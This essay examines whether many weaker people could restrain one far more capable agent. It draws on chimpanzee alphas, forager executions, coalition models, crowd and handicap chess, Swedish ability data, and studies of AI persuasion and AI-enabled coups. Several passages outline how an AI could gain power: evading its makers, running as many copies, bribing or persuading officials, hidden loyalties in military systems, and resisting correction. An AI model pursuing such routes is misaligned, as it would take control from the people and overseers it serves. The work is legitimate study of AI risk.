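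The death of Pimu, an alpha chimpanzee at Mahale in Tanzania, comes closest to an assassination. He was grooming a rival called Primus when, for no obvious reason, he bit Primus on the hand. Primus bit back, and the two fought while other males tried to part them. Primus had gone by the time four more males arrived and attacked Pimu, who was already wounded. The attack continued on and off for more than two hours, although two males made some effort to defend him. Alofu, who led the attack, became the new alpha. He had apparently heard the fight and seen an opportunity, so the attack needed no planning.

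The pattern in these thirteen cases supports Harvey's point that an ape coalition replaces the alpha but keeps the position, though the sample is small and in three cases observers saw only the aftermath. Foragers can avoid this because the group often delegates the killing in advance to one man, typically a relative of the victim, who carries it out by ambush. If he acted without the group's agreement, the others might see him as the next danger and kill him too. The agreement also prevents him from taking the dead man's place.

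Wrangham admits three weaknesses in the execution hypothesis. One is that nobody has worked out in a formal model when subordinates gain by killing an alpha before he attacks them. Killing him might leave them worse off if he contributes a lot to group activities. Wrangham assumes that they always gain when the alpha is selfish and they can kill him at little risk to themselves, before he has time to gather allies.

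Another weakness is that nobody knows how often people executed one another in the Pleistocene, the period from about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago. There is little direct evidence even for recent foragers, who tended to give up capital punishment very quickly. Wrangham therefore uses signs of self-domestication as indirect evidence, which depends on the assumption that the same killings caused both self-domestication and morality.

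The remaining difficulty is that chimpanzees also kill members of their own group but have not become more docile or more moral. Wrangham's answer is that humans have language, which requires that people could already conspire before self-domestication began and that other human species such as Neanderthals were less able to, since they show no signs of self-domestication. Wrangham concedes that nobody seems to have explained why only our ancestors developed such sophisticated language.

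Bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, show that a coalition can restrain aggressive males without language. Female bonobos regularly join forces to defeat males who attack them. If enough females are nearby when a male becomes aggressive, they can respond without planning an ambush. Bonobo groups still have an alpha male, though he usually owes his position to his mother's support. Language may therefore be necessary to get rid of the alpha, but not to limit what he can do.

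Killing may not be necessary either. Del Savio and Mameli, whose work Wrangham discusses, argue that groups could have controlled bullies by shutting them out. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown this to work without the threat of execution, and that a bully who is punished but left alive can hit back. His reply is plausible but hard to test, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Thomson and colleagues note that foragers' sanctions against leaders are usually mild and rarely physical.

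### Were early societies equal?

Boehm and Wrangham both take recent foragers as a guide to the distant past. In 1991 the anthropologist Bruce Knauft described the history of hierarchy as a U, high among our ape-like ancestors, low through a long period of egalitarian foraging, and rising again once people began to farm. Critics dispute that hierarchy was low during the foraging period.

Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022, in work that Thomson and colleagues summarise, that today's foragers may be a poor guide to how people lived when foragers had the best land to themselves. Farmers and states have often pushed today's foragers onto poor land, and many foragers deal regularly with farming neighbours. Singh and Glowacki also argue that anthropologists have underestimated how many groups were fairly settled, divided into ranks and able to cooperate on a large scale long before farming.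 David Graeber and David Wengrow made a similar argument in 2021, using archaeological evidence from the past 20,000 years.

Thomson and colleagues first searched a database for passages on status and social stratification among foragers worldwide. The first 400 paragraphs they coded seldom mentioned equality and more often described some kind of hierarchy, though they acknowledge that their search terms may have skewed this result. They then chose to focus on African groups, partly because these are among the most egalitarian that anthropologists know of. Their study is therefore a good guide to how egalitarian foragers stay equal, but it can't show that most foragers were ever egalitarian.

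This evidence can't settle what politics was like 300,000 years ago. The archaeology that Graeber and Wengrow use doesn't go back nearly that far, and the fossils that do don't show who gave orders. But more recent cases matter most for premise 2. The foragers of North America's Pacific Northwest coast had nobles and slaves. These foragers were no less equal in natural ability than the !Kung, and they also had language and weapons. The difference was that they lived in settled villages and stored large amounts of food. People are easier to dominate when leaving would mean abandoning their stores.

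### Chiefs, kings and dictators

Large societies are the clearest evidence that equal ability doesn't prevent domination. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, Boehm contrasts societies without chiefs, where the rank and file dominate and are committed to equality, with powerful chiefdoms, kingdoms and early states, which have no such commitment. Yet the people in the larger societies were the same kind of people and disliked being dominated just as much.

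There is no reason to think that despots were far more intelligent than their subjects. Their intelligence was never tested, but under hereditary rule a king's eldest son inherits the throne whether he is clever or not. Rank among animals need not follow ability either. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng et al.) notes that in models of animal conflict, rank can depend on conventional signs such as age or inherited status, as well as on who wins fights. If everyone expects the others to obey the king's son, each has a reason to obey him too.

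Despots had other people's help, so their rule is consistent with Hart's view, but it refutes any version of premise 2 in which equality alone is enough to prevent domination. Subjects can band together to bring a ruler down, but guards and officials can also band together to keep him in place, and equal ability doesn't determine which coalition will form.

Rulers are harder to overthrow in large groups. A forager band usually has 25 to 50 members, so the people who need to agree already know one another and can talk in private. In a kingdom, discontented subjects are mostly strangers, and anyone they approach may be an informer. A handful of people can kill a man with a few companions, but overcoming an army may take thousands, and larger plots are harder to keep secret. If each conspirator has a one in fifty chance of betraying the plot, whatever the others do, five conspirators would keep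 it secret about 90% of the time, but a hundred would do so only about 13% of the time.

Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. People have stopped individuals from dominating human groups through their ability to act together against someone who is mortal, has to sleep and can be taken by surprise. This requires rough equality of power, because no plot would succeed against someone whom no group could hurt. But people must also be able to find one another, agree, and strike before their target learns of the plan. A ruler with guards and informers can prevent that, even though he is as mortal as his subjects.

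## Could many weaker people together still stop one far more capable agent?

An agent could be stronger than any one person and still be weaker than all eight billion or so people combined. If abilities added up, people could together stop an agent millions of times as powerful as one person. But a group loses some of its combined strength to keeping its members working together, and the loss grows with the size of the group. Whether numbers can make up for a large gap in ability depends on how fast that loss grows.

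### A model of coalitions

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, tried to explain how language could have turned an ape-like hierarchy into the equality of forager bands. They simulated 15 males, each with a dominance score that combines his will and ability to dominate others with his resentment at being dominated. The score changes with age:

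dominance score = personal strength × sin(π × age/50)

Personal strength is a random number between 0.01 and 1, with a median of 0.1. The age factor is 0 at birth, rises to 1 at age 25 and returns to 0 at 50, when the male dies and a newborn replaces him.

Males can form coalitions. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a coordination factor, which depends on the number of members, N:

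g(N) = gmax / (1 + (N/K)^h)

The factor represents how well the members can use gossip to share their resentment and plan together. Its maximum, gmax, rises as language improves. K is the coalition size at which the factor falls to half of gmax, and h determines how steeply it falls. In the main runs K was 150 and h was 2, so for a group of 15 the factor was only about 1% below gmax.

In each simulated year, members of the lowest-ranking coalition can leave one at a time to join another individual or group. A male may join only if he raises the group's score and the new score is higher than his own. When no further move raises any group's score, everyone ages a year and the process repeats. Calmettes and Weiss ran the simulation for 100 years at each value of gmax, increasing it from zero in steps of 0.01.

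At low values of gmax, the strongest male ruled alone. At about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 began to outscore him, but it lost its lead whenever an exceptionally strong male reached his prime. Above about 0.35, the coalition always ruled. Smaller coalitions also formed, but none ever ranked first.

The sudden switch follows from the formula. Suppose the strongest male scores 0.6 and the scores of all 15 males, including his, add up to 4. If gmax is 0.15, the full coalition scores about 0.59 and he stays in charge. At 0.16, it scores about 0.63 and he loses. Calmettes and Weiss acknowledge that a large enough gmax makes this inevitable, and they describe their model as a possible scenario. It shows that selfish individuals could create equality if language made their coalitions effective enough, but it isn't evidence that they did.

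The coalition of all 15 also includes the defeated alpha, whose score counts towards it. Calmettes and Weiss argue that he has no allies, so he must either join or fall to the bottom. We can't assume a superintelligent agent would join a coalition against itself.

They also tested what happens when some members don't do their share. They multiplied each possible coalition's score by a random number between 0 (nobody helps) and 1 (everybody helps). The switch came at 0.18 instead of 0.15, but the number for the final ruling coalition was always above 0.95, because the males kept regrouping until they found a combination in which almost everyone cooperated. If half the effort had been missing, gmax would have had to be twice as high. The test therefore shows that a coalition can succeed if it has time to find reliable members, but not that it can succeed with unreliable ones.

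### Is there a limit to what numbers can do?

Calmettes and Weiss did not apply their formula to an agent stronger than any human, so the following calculation extends their model and is not one of their results. Suppose that gmax is 1, every person scores 1, and the agent stays outside the coalition. A coalition of N people then scores:

N / (1 + (N/150)^2)

Fifteen people score 14.9, and 150 people score 75, the maximum. Three hundred people score only 60, because doubling the group from 150 cuts the coordination factor from a half to a fifth. An agent that scored above 75 would beat a coalition of any size.

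This limit depends heavily on K and h:

| People in the coalition | Score if K = 150, h = 2 | Score if K = 1,000,000, h = 2 | Score if K = 150, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.9 | 15 | 11.4 |
| 150 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 1,500 | 14.9 | 1,500 | 360 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 500,000 | about 12,100 |
| 8,000,000,000 | almost 0 | 125 | about 1.1 million |

When h is 2, the limit is half of K, so raising K to a million raises the limit to 500,000. If K is 150, lowering h from 2 to 1 raises the limit from 75 to 150. If h is below 1, there is no limit, because each new member adds more than he takes away. Writing, law and states may have raised K or lowered h, since they help strangers to cooperate. Calmettes and Weiss suggest a higher K or a lower h for the Iroquois Confederation and the tribes of eighteenth-century Montenegro, which kept an egalitarian ethos in much larger groups.

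The figure of 75 therefore deserves little weight. Calmettes and Weiss chose h arbitrarily and took K from Dunbar's number, a supposed limit of about 150 on the stable relationships a person can maintain. *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* explains that the number came from extending to humans a trend between primates' group size and the size of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Several later studies found no significant relationship between the two. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* supports the number more directly with Christmas card lists, phone calls and other records, in which the average size of personal networks ranged from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. But even if 150 is right for relationships, this doesn't show that a coalition of 150 works at half strength, as the formula assumes.

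Large societies get around the limit partly because their members don't all have to know one another. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* assumes that the cost of coordination grows roughly with the number of pairs of people. That assumption also implies that there is a best group size and that larger societies should break up into groups of that size, but they don't do this for production. One reason is that a chain of command reduces the number of links needed. There are more than 1.1 million pairs among 1,500 people, but 1,499 links connect them all if everyone except the person at the top takes orders from one superior.

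A chain of command also brings back the danger the coalition was meant to remove, since a general can turn his army against the people it protects. And a stronger agent that could not defeat a million soldiers might still be able to bribe, deceive or kill a few commanders.

### Dividing the coalition

In the model everyone resents the alpha, but real rulers have guards and officials, and a capable agent could recruit supporters too. Suppose an agent scores 50 and faces 150 people, who together score 75. If 30 of them change sides and both sides follow the same formula, the agent's side scores 77 and the remaining 120 people score 73. The agent needs to win over only one person in five, by paying them, threatening them or convincing them that the others are about to give in.

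The model also assumes that abilities add up. This is roughly true of people pushing a car, but not of people making a decision together. According to *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2018), a crowd that jointly controlled a video game took about ten times as long to finish it as an average person would. The crowd got stuck in some places for more than a day, and its members fought over whether to decide moves by vote.

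Adding people to a group helps more when its members know different things. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) modelled groups choosing which projects to fund. As the groups grew, every method of combining their members' judgements eventually did better than leaving the choice to three experts. But adding people helped little when the members' expertise overlapped, because the newcomers would give nearly the same answer.

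### Crowds against chess champions

A crowd playing chess gets no more pieces than its opponent, so crowd matches test only pooled judgement. In 1999 Kasparov played one game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. On each turn, the crowd played the move that got the most votes. Four young players recommended moves, and anyone could discuss them on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

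The crowd did well because it was organised. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers, collected the forum's suggestions and refutations in one shared analysis. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and the voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Computer analysis later proved that the position after the crowd's 50th move was a draw. On move 54 the voters followed Krush again, and her move lost the game. Kasparov revealed afterwards that he had read the forum throughout. The crowd had to coordinate in public, so it couldn't keep its plans secret from him.

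The crowd did better in Carlsen's 2025 game. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that players on Chess.com, advised by five coaches, forced a draw after 32 moves. The game began with the back-row pieces in random positions, which made memorised openings less useful. Each side had 24 hours for a move, according to KIRO 7. The crowd nearly lost a piece on its fifth move, when 35% voted for a blunder and the better move won by only 700 votes. It cast 508,000 votes in all, about 16,000 a move, so about one in nine of the 143,000 who had joined voted on a typical move.

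Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in a similar game in 2024. Carlsen's draw against a larger crowd doesn't show that larger crowds are stronger, because the champions and starting positions were different. Carlsen also said that he had played imprecisely after getting a slight advantage.

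In all these games the gap in ability was small. Strong players advised the crowds, which in 1999 also had chess programs. We can't rule out that some voters in 2025 secretly used a program, which would have been a much better adviser than any human. A crowd that can only draw with Carlsen would presumably lose to Stockfish on a phone, since Carlsen has no practical chance against it.

### Giving the weaker side more pieces

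Numbers can also bring people more resources, and a better test of this is handicap chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing such games against the chess engine Stockfish. His rating of about 1100 would give him almost no chance in an even game, but with enough extra material he usually won. He won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, half when it lacked both bishops, and about 90% when it lacked its queen, the most powerful piece.

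But Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. A reply to the experiment in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that a program that expects perfect play passes up attacks that would work against humans, who make mistakes. Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela, a free chess program, for odds games.

The training made a large difference. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary version of Leela that started without a knight in March 2024, and won six games, lost two and drew two. In December Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, played the specially trained version and won one game, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a bigger win over another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, who won only two of 18 games. The program still started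 without a knight, but it had become better at exploiting human mistakes.

People do much better against a chess engine when they have time to think. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the result of an eight-game match in which each player had an hour or more for their moves. Benjamin, who had an extra knight, won two games, lost one and drew five. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, had the same advantage but only three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, and he lost 8.5–0.5.

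In November 2025, a group of strong players in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela, starting each game with an extra rook, which is worth more than a knight, and 90 minutes to play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. It estimates that, with an extra rook, the difference between fast and slow games is worth about 600 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent is expected to score about 3% of the points.

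People can also learn to use their advantage over a stronger opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for beating the chess engine Leela at fast chess when it started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead, 20 to 14.

These games suggest that people with a large enough advantage in resources can beat a much more capable opponent. How large the advantage must be seems to depend on how well the opponent understands people and how fast people must respond. Outside chess, the stronger agent might be able to force people to act in a hurry.

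Chess is a limited guide because its rules prevent most of what either side would do in a real conflict. Both sides see the whole board and take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still makes only one move at a time. It can't win over its opponent's pieces or build new ones, and its opponent can't switch it off. Clancy suggests that chess may also leave too little room for radically new strategies, in which case greater intelligence would matter more in less restricted settings. We can therefore learn from the games that numbers and resources sometimes matter, but not how many people would be enough.

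### One body or many copies

Even an exceptionally able man has one body, has to sleep, can be taken by surprise and will eventually die. These limits help his opponents largely regardless of his ability, and some of them don't apply to software.

Someone who kills a tyrant has to succeed only once, but people fighting a program that runs on many machines may have to find and stop every copy. If they had a 90% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, they would have about a 35% chance of stopping all of ten copies, but only about a 0.5% chance of stopping all of fifty. Their chances would be much better if the copies shared a flaw that let one method disable them all, or if they could run only on rare hardware in a few buildings. On a smaller scale, the Leela Chess Zero project reports that one graphics card in a home computer could run its chess program against 22 opponents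 at once, but anyone in the house could have unplugged the computer.

A program doesn't need sleep, but it stops running if its computer crashes or restarts. Leela Chess Zero reports that one of Leela's games in Jerusalem ended in a draw because of a computer crash. Leela forfeited another game elsewhere when a Windows update restarted its machine. A second copy on another computer could have taken over, but a sleeping person has no copy that can do the same.

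In Calmettes and Weiss's model, every alpha weakens with age and eventually dies. When gmax is between about 0.15 and 0.35, the coalition rules only while no exceptionally strong male is in his prime. If an agent never weakened, its opponents could not wait for it to decline. Hardware wears out, but a program can move to new hardware before that happens.

It is harder to judge whether people could take the agent by surprise. A program that could read people's messages day and night would make a secret plot much more difficult. But copying can help people too, because with their own copy of the program they could test an attack on it, restore it to its earlier state, and repeat this until an attack worked. The copy would remember none of the attempts. Foragers had no such way to rehearse an ambush on a man they meant to kill. The rehearsals would be less useful if the running program had learned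 or changed since people copied it.

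## Does greater intelligence bring power over others?

A common objection to Hibbard's premise that intelligence is the ultimate source of power is that the cleverest people don't rule the rest. Sweden is a good place to check this because its army used to test the intelligence of nearly every man at about 18, so researchers can compare the scores with the positions these men later reached.

### How clever are the people in charge?

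*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The army had tested their reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists had interviewed them and rated traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He had ranked above 92% of men in the interview and was taller than 74% of them. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability, yet the median one earned more than 99.9% of the population. Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of that extra pay to cognitive ability, interview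 rating and height combined.

They also weighted the three traits by how well each predicted who would become a chief executive. The interview counted for 58%, the test for 31% and height for 12%, so an extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Many may not have wanted the job, but for every man who ran a large company, more than a hundred of these men were managers in lower positions.

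Politicians are closer to what Hobbes and Hart had in mind. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used the same army tests and found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations (roughly 10 IQ points) above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.84 (roughly 13 points). Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so they didn't owe their positions only to their families. But doctors scored higher than either group, and mayors scored lower than members of parliament even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

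The evidence on top earners is mixed. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared test scores with wages for 59,000 Swedish men. The men earned those wages between the ages of 35 and 45, according to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

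Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Extremely able people are rare, so moderately able people who got lucky early outnumber them at the top.

But the plateau doesn't appear in neighbouring Finland and Norway. In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar records from Finland and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale. Of the best-paid 1% of men, 29% had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. He then studied both countries with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using data on more than 350,000 men in each. Cowen (2024) reprinted their abstract in the Marginal Revolution blog post *IQ matters more at the very top*.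 The abstract reports the same steep rise in both countries, and adds that almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores, while some high-scoring men earned very little.

Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. Wages may also be a poor measure of the power of the rich, who often live on income from their assets. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found that cognitive ability predicts Swedes' income from capital much better than their earnings from work.

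Whichever country is more typical, intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, but most of the cleverest people never hold one. Hibbard's premise is too strong as a description of power among humans.

### Why a weak effect among people might not stay weak

The usual reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for its full effect to show. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. Suppose a person's influence is the sum of his ability and his luck, and that luck varies three times as much as ability:

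correlation between ability and influence = 1 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32

Ability then accounts for only a tenth of the differences in influence. Now suppose the contestants include machines as well as people, so that ability varies ten times as much as before, while luck varies as it did:

correlation between ability and influence = 10 / √(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96

Ability now accounts for more than nine-tenths of the differences in influence, even though an extra unit of ability adds exactly as much influence as before. The Swedish test also gives its top score to the best 4% of men, so it can't distinguish a clever manager from a one-in-a-million genius.

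The reply shows that the studies of executives and politicians don't refute Hibbard, but not that he is right about machines. The example assumes that each extra unit of ability keeps bringing the same amount of influence, and nobody has measured what happens beyond the human range. The benefit of extra ability could level off, as pay data suggest it does in Sweden, or grow, as they suggest it does in Finland and Norway.

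### Was it intelligence that made humans powerful?

Defenders of Hibbard's premise therefore often turn to his comparison between humans and other species. Bostrom argues that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans far more power than other species. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on his book, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis points out that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared without bringing a comparable gain in power. For example, elephants don't rule mice, although their brains are thousands of times heavier.

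David Chapman (2023), in *Better without AI*, makes a similar objection from human history. He argues that people with brains like ours had no more power than chimpanzees for most of their past, and became powerful only by accumulating culture. This is exaggerated, since early humans had fire and good spears and spread over several continents. But Chapman is right that human power has grown enormously in the last ten thousand years, and there is no sign that individual brains improved to match. A modern engineer alone in a forest could not make a phone, or even the steel for a decent knife.

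If culture is what made humans powerful, a machine has an advantage over early humans, because it doesn't have to spend 300,000 years inventing farming, writing and chemistry. People have already written down most of what it would need to know. Developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and a sufficiently capable model could add its own discoveries. But culture also includes unwritten skills, factories, roads and millions of people who know their jobs, so a machine that had learned from books how to make steel would still need a steelworks to produce it.

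In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people have always increased theirs with tools. They see AI as one more tool, and think what matters is how much power people choose to give it. A company can, for example, let a program recommend payments without letting it make them. They also expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI, because organisations must change how they work and will be cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

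Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability and permission are different things. A brilliant program with no access to anything can do little. But a company that lets its programs act without approval saves time and wages, so its competitors have a reason to do the same. People can also be talked into giving power away. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades, though not in quite that situation.

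### An experiment in persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person who argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

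The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
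| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They didn't become significantly more persuasive, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. So the AI may have won by saying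 more rather than understanding people better. This is still an advantage in ability, but a crude one, and a campaigner with an AI assistant could have it too.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

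These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

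The experiments count against Narayanan and Kapoor's general doubt that AI could outdo trained persuaders, but they don't test the prediction itself. Giving away a few pence from a bonus is hardly acting against one's interests. The participants were also volunteers, paid to read a stranger's messages, and nobody argued the other side. To get an officer to hand over control of weapons, a machine would have to persuade someone with much more to lose, whose colleagues would probably object. But it could talk to thousands of officers and would need only a few to agree.

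### Rulers need other people

Even if intelligence brings power, a ruler who needs his subjects has to give them something in return. This check works even when people are unequal, because a genius who can't grow his own food depends on farmers as much as anyone else.

Hume (1741), in *Of the First Principles of Government*, is surprised by how easily the few govern the many. He argues that because the governed always have more force, their rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", meaning people's belief that the government benefits them or has a right to rule. Even a sultan of Egypt who drove his subjects like animals had to lead his guards, the Mamluks, like men, by winning them over. The Mamluks, soldiers whom the sultans had bought as slaves, were strong enough to take over Egypt themselves in 1250.

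Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues (2003) made this idea more exact in *The Logic of Political Survival*. Their selectorate theory distinguishes everyone who might have a say in choosing the ruler from the smaller group whose support he needs to stay in office. Suppose a dictator has a billion dollars a year to share among 1,000 essential supporters, or a million each. A rival also needs 1,000 supporters but can choose them from a pool of 100,000. A supporter who deserts to the rival therefore has only about a 1% chance of a lasting place, which is worth $10,000 a year on average. The dictator can keep his supporters for far less than a million each, and he has little reason to spend money on everyone else. In a democracy the essential group is too large to bribe, so a leader does better to spend on things that benefit everybody, such as roads and schools.

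The theory explains why dependence on other people protects some of those people much better than others, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that many of the original findings disappear when one properly controls for how democratic a country is.

Slavery shows most clearly that being needed isn't enough to protect people from domination. Plantation owners depended completely on the people who worked their fields, but those people could not safely refuse to work, because the owners had overseers, patrols and the state on their side. Labour gives workers power only if they can withhold it, and that often depends on whether armed people are willing to force them to work. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders of the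 elite units they needed refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days.

### If machines did the work and the fighting

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove rulers' need for workers. They compare AI with oil, which lets a state neglect its citizens because its revenue doesn't depend on their work. A state that relies on taxes needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI did most of the work, they argue, governments and companies would lose their reason to invest in people.

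The comparison is plausible, but the effect of oil is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that already strong institutions can survive when the state's income no longer depends on its people's work. But Norway still needs human police, soldiers and civil servants, so its example doesn't show what would happen if machines replaced them too.

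Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider that case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The report describes three ways in which someone could use AI to seize power without many human helpers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only him.
- A developer could hide a loyalty to himself in systems that the army later adopted.
- A small group could get exclusive use of AI that was good enough at planning, hacking or designing weapons to overpower everyone else.

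The danger depends on whom the AI systems obey. The report therefore recommends that developers make their systems refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest ones.

Armies may be slow to trust such machines, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and a plotter would have to wait until armies had adopted enough of them. But he wouldn't need to replace the whole army. In Moscow the attackers needed only enough force to take one building. However, if a dictator replaced 1,000 officers with machines maintained by ten engineers, each engineer would be much better placed to overthrow him than any officer had been.

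People can lose influence without anyone planning a coup. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Each time a firm or ministry replaces people with AI to save money, that need weakens a little. A state that collected most of its taxes from automated companies would have more reason to please the companies than the voters, and the companies could use their money to change the rules in their favour.

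One objection is that people could keep their power without working. Pensioners don't work, yet governments court them because they vote. People could also own shares in the automated companies and use AI to look after their interests. The argument therefore depends on the claim that votes and property rights would stop protecting people once nobody needed them. The example of pensioners doesn't settle this, because they live among workers, police and soldiers who expect to become pensioners themselves. If machines replaced those workers, police and soldiers, far fewer people with the power to defend the law would have a personal reason to do so.

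### What machines still need from people

In 2026, AI systems still depend heavily on people. The most advanced chips come mostly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes them with printing machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Thousands of other firms supply the lenses, gases and spare parts. People also build the data centres, keep the power stations running and repair what breaks.

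When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty hardware was the main cause. Software restarted training nearly every time without much human help, but it couldn't replace a burnt-out chip.

An agent that killed or alienated everyone who did these jobs would soon be in trouble. This makes a sudden takeover less attractive to any machine that plans ahead, but it doesn't mean each technician could block one. Most people at a power station don't know what their electricity is used for, and they go to work because somebody pays them. A machine with money could pay them too. To use their leverage, the workers would have to discover what they were helping and agree to stop, which is harder for strangers in several countries than for a band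 of 30 foragers. Their leverage would also shrink as robots took over more of the work, and existing chips would keep running for years after the factories closed.

### An AI that rules and a person who rules through AI

No longer needing other people's cooperation could help a human seize power, just as it could help a machine. A person who ruled through obedient machines would still be mortal, and might be killed by a member of his own household. He would also still have human desires, perhaps for praise, revenge or a safe future for his children. An AI that ruled for itself would have fewer of these weaknesses, but it would have to escape the control of its makers and owners, while a human ruler would have their help.

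The two dangers call for partly opposite safeguards. A machine that always obeyed its owner would never take power for itself, but it would make an ideal guard for a dictator. One that refused to obey him would be safer in his hands, but it would have to judge which orders to refuse, and it might judge badly or resist people trying to correct it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar try to avoid this problem by proposing that machines refuse only a narrow set of orders, chiefly those that would help someone seize power illegally. That would work best where the law was clear and the person giving the orders didn't control how it was interpreted.

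## Would a superintelligent agent try to preserve itself?

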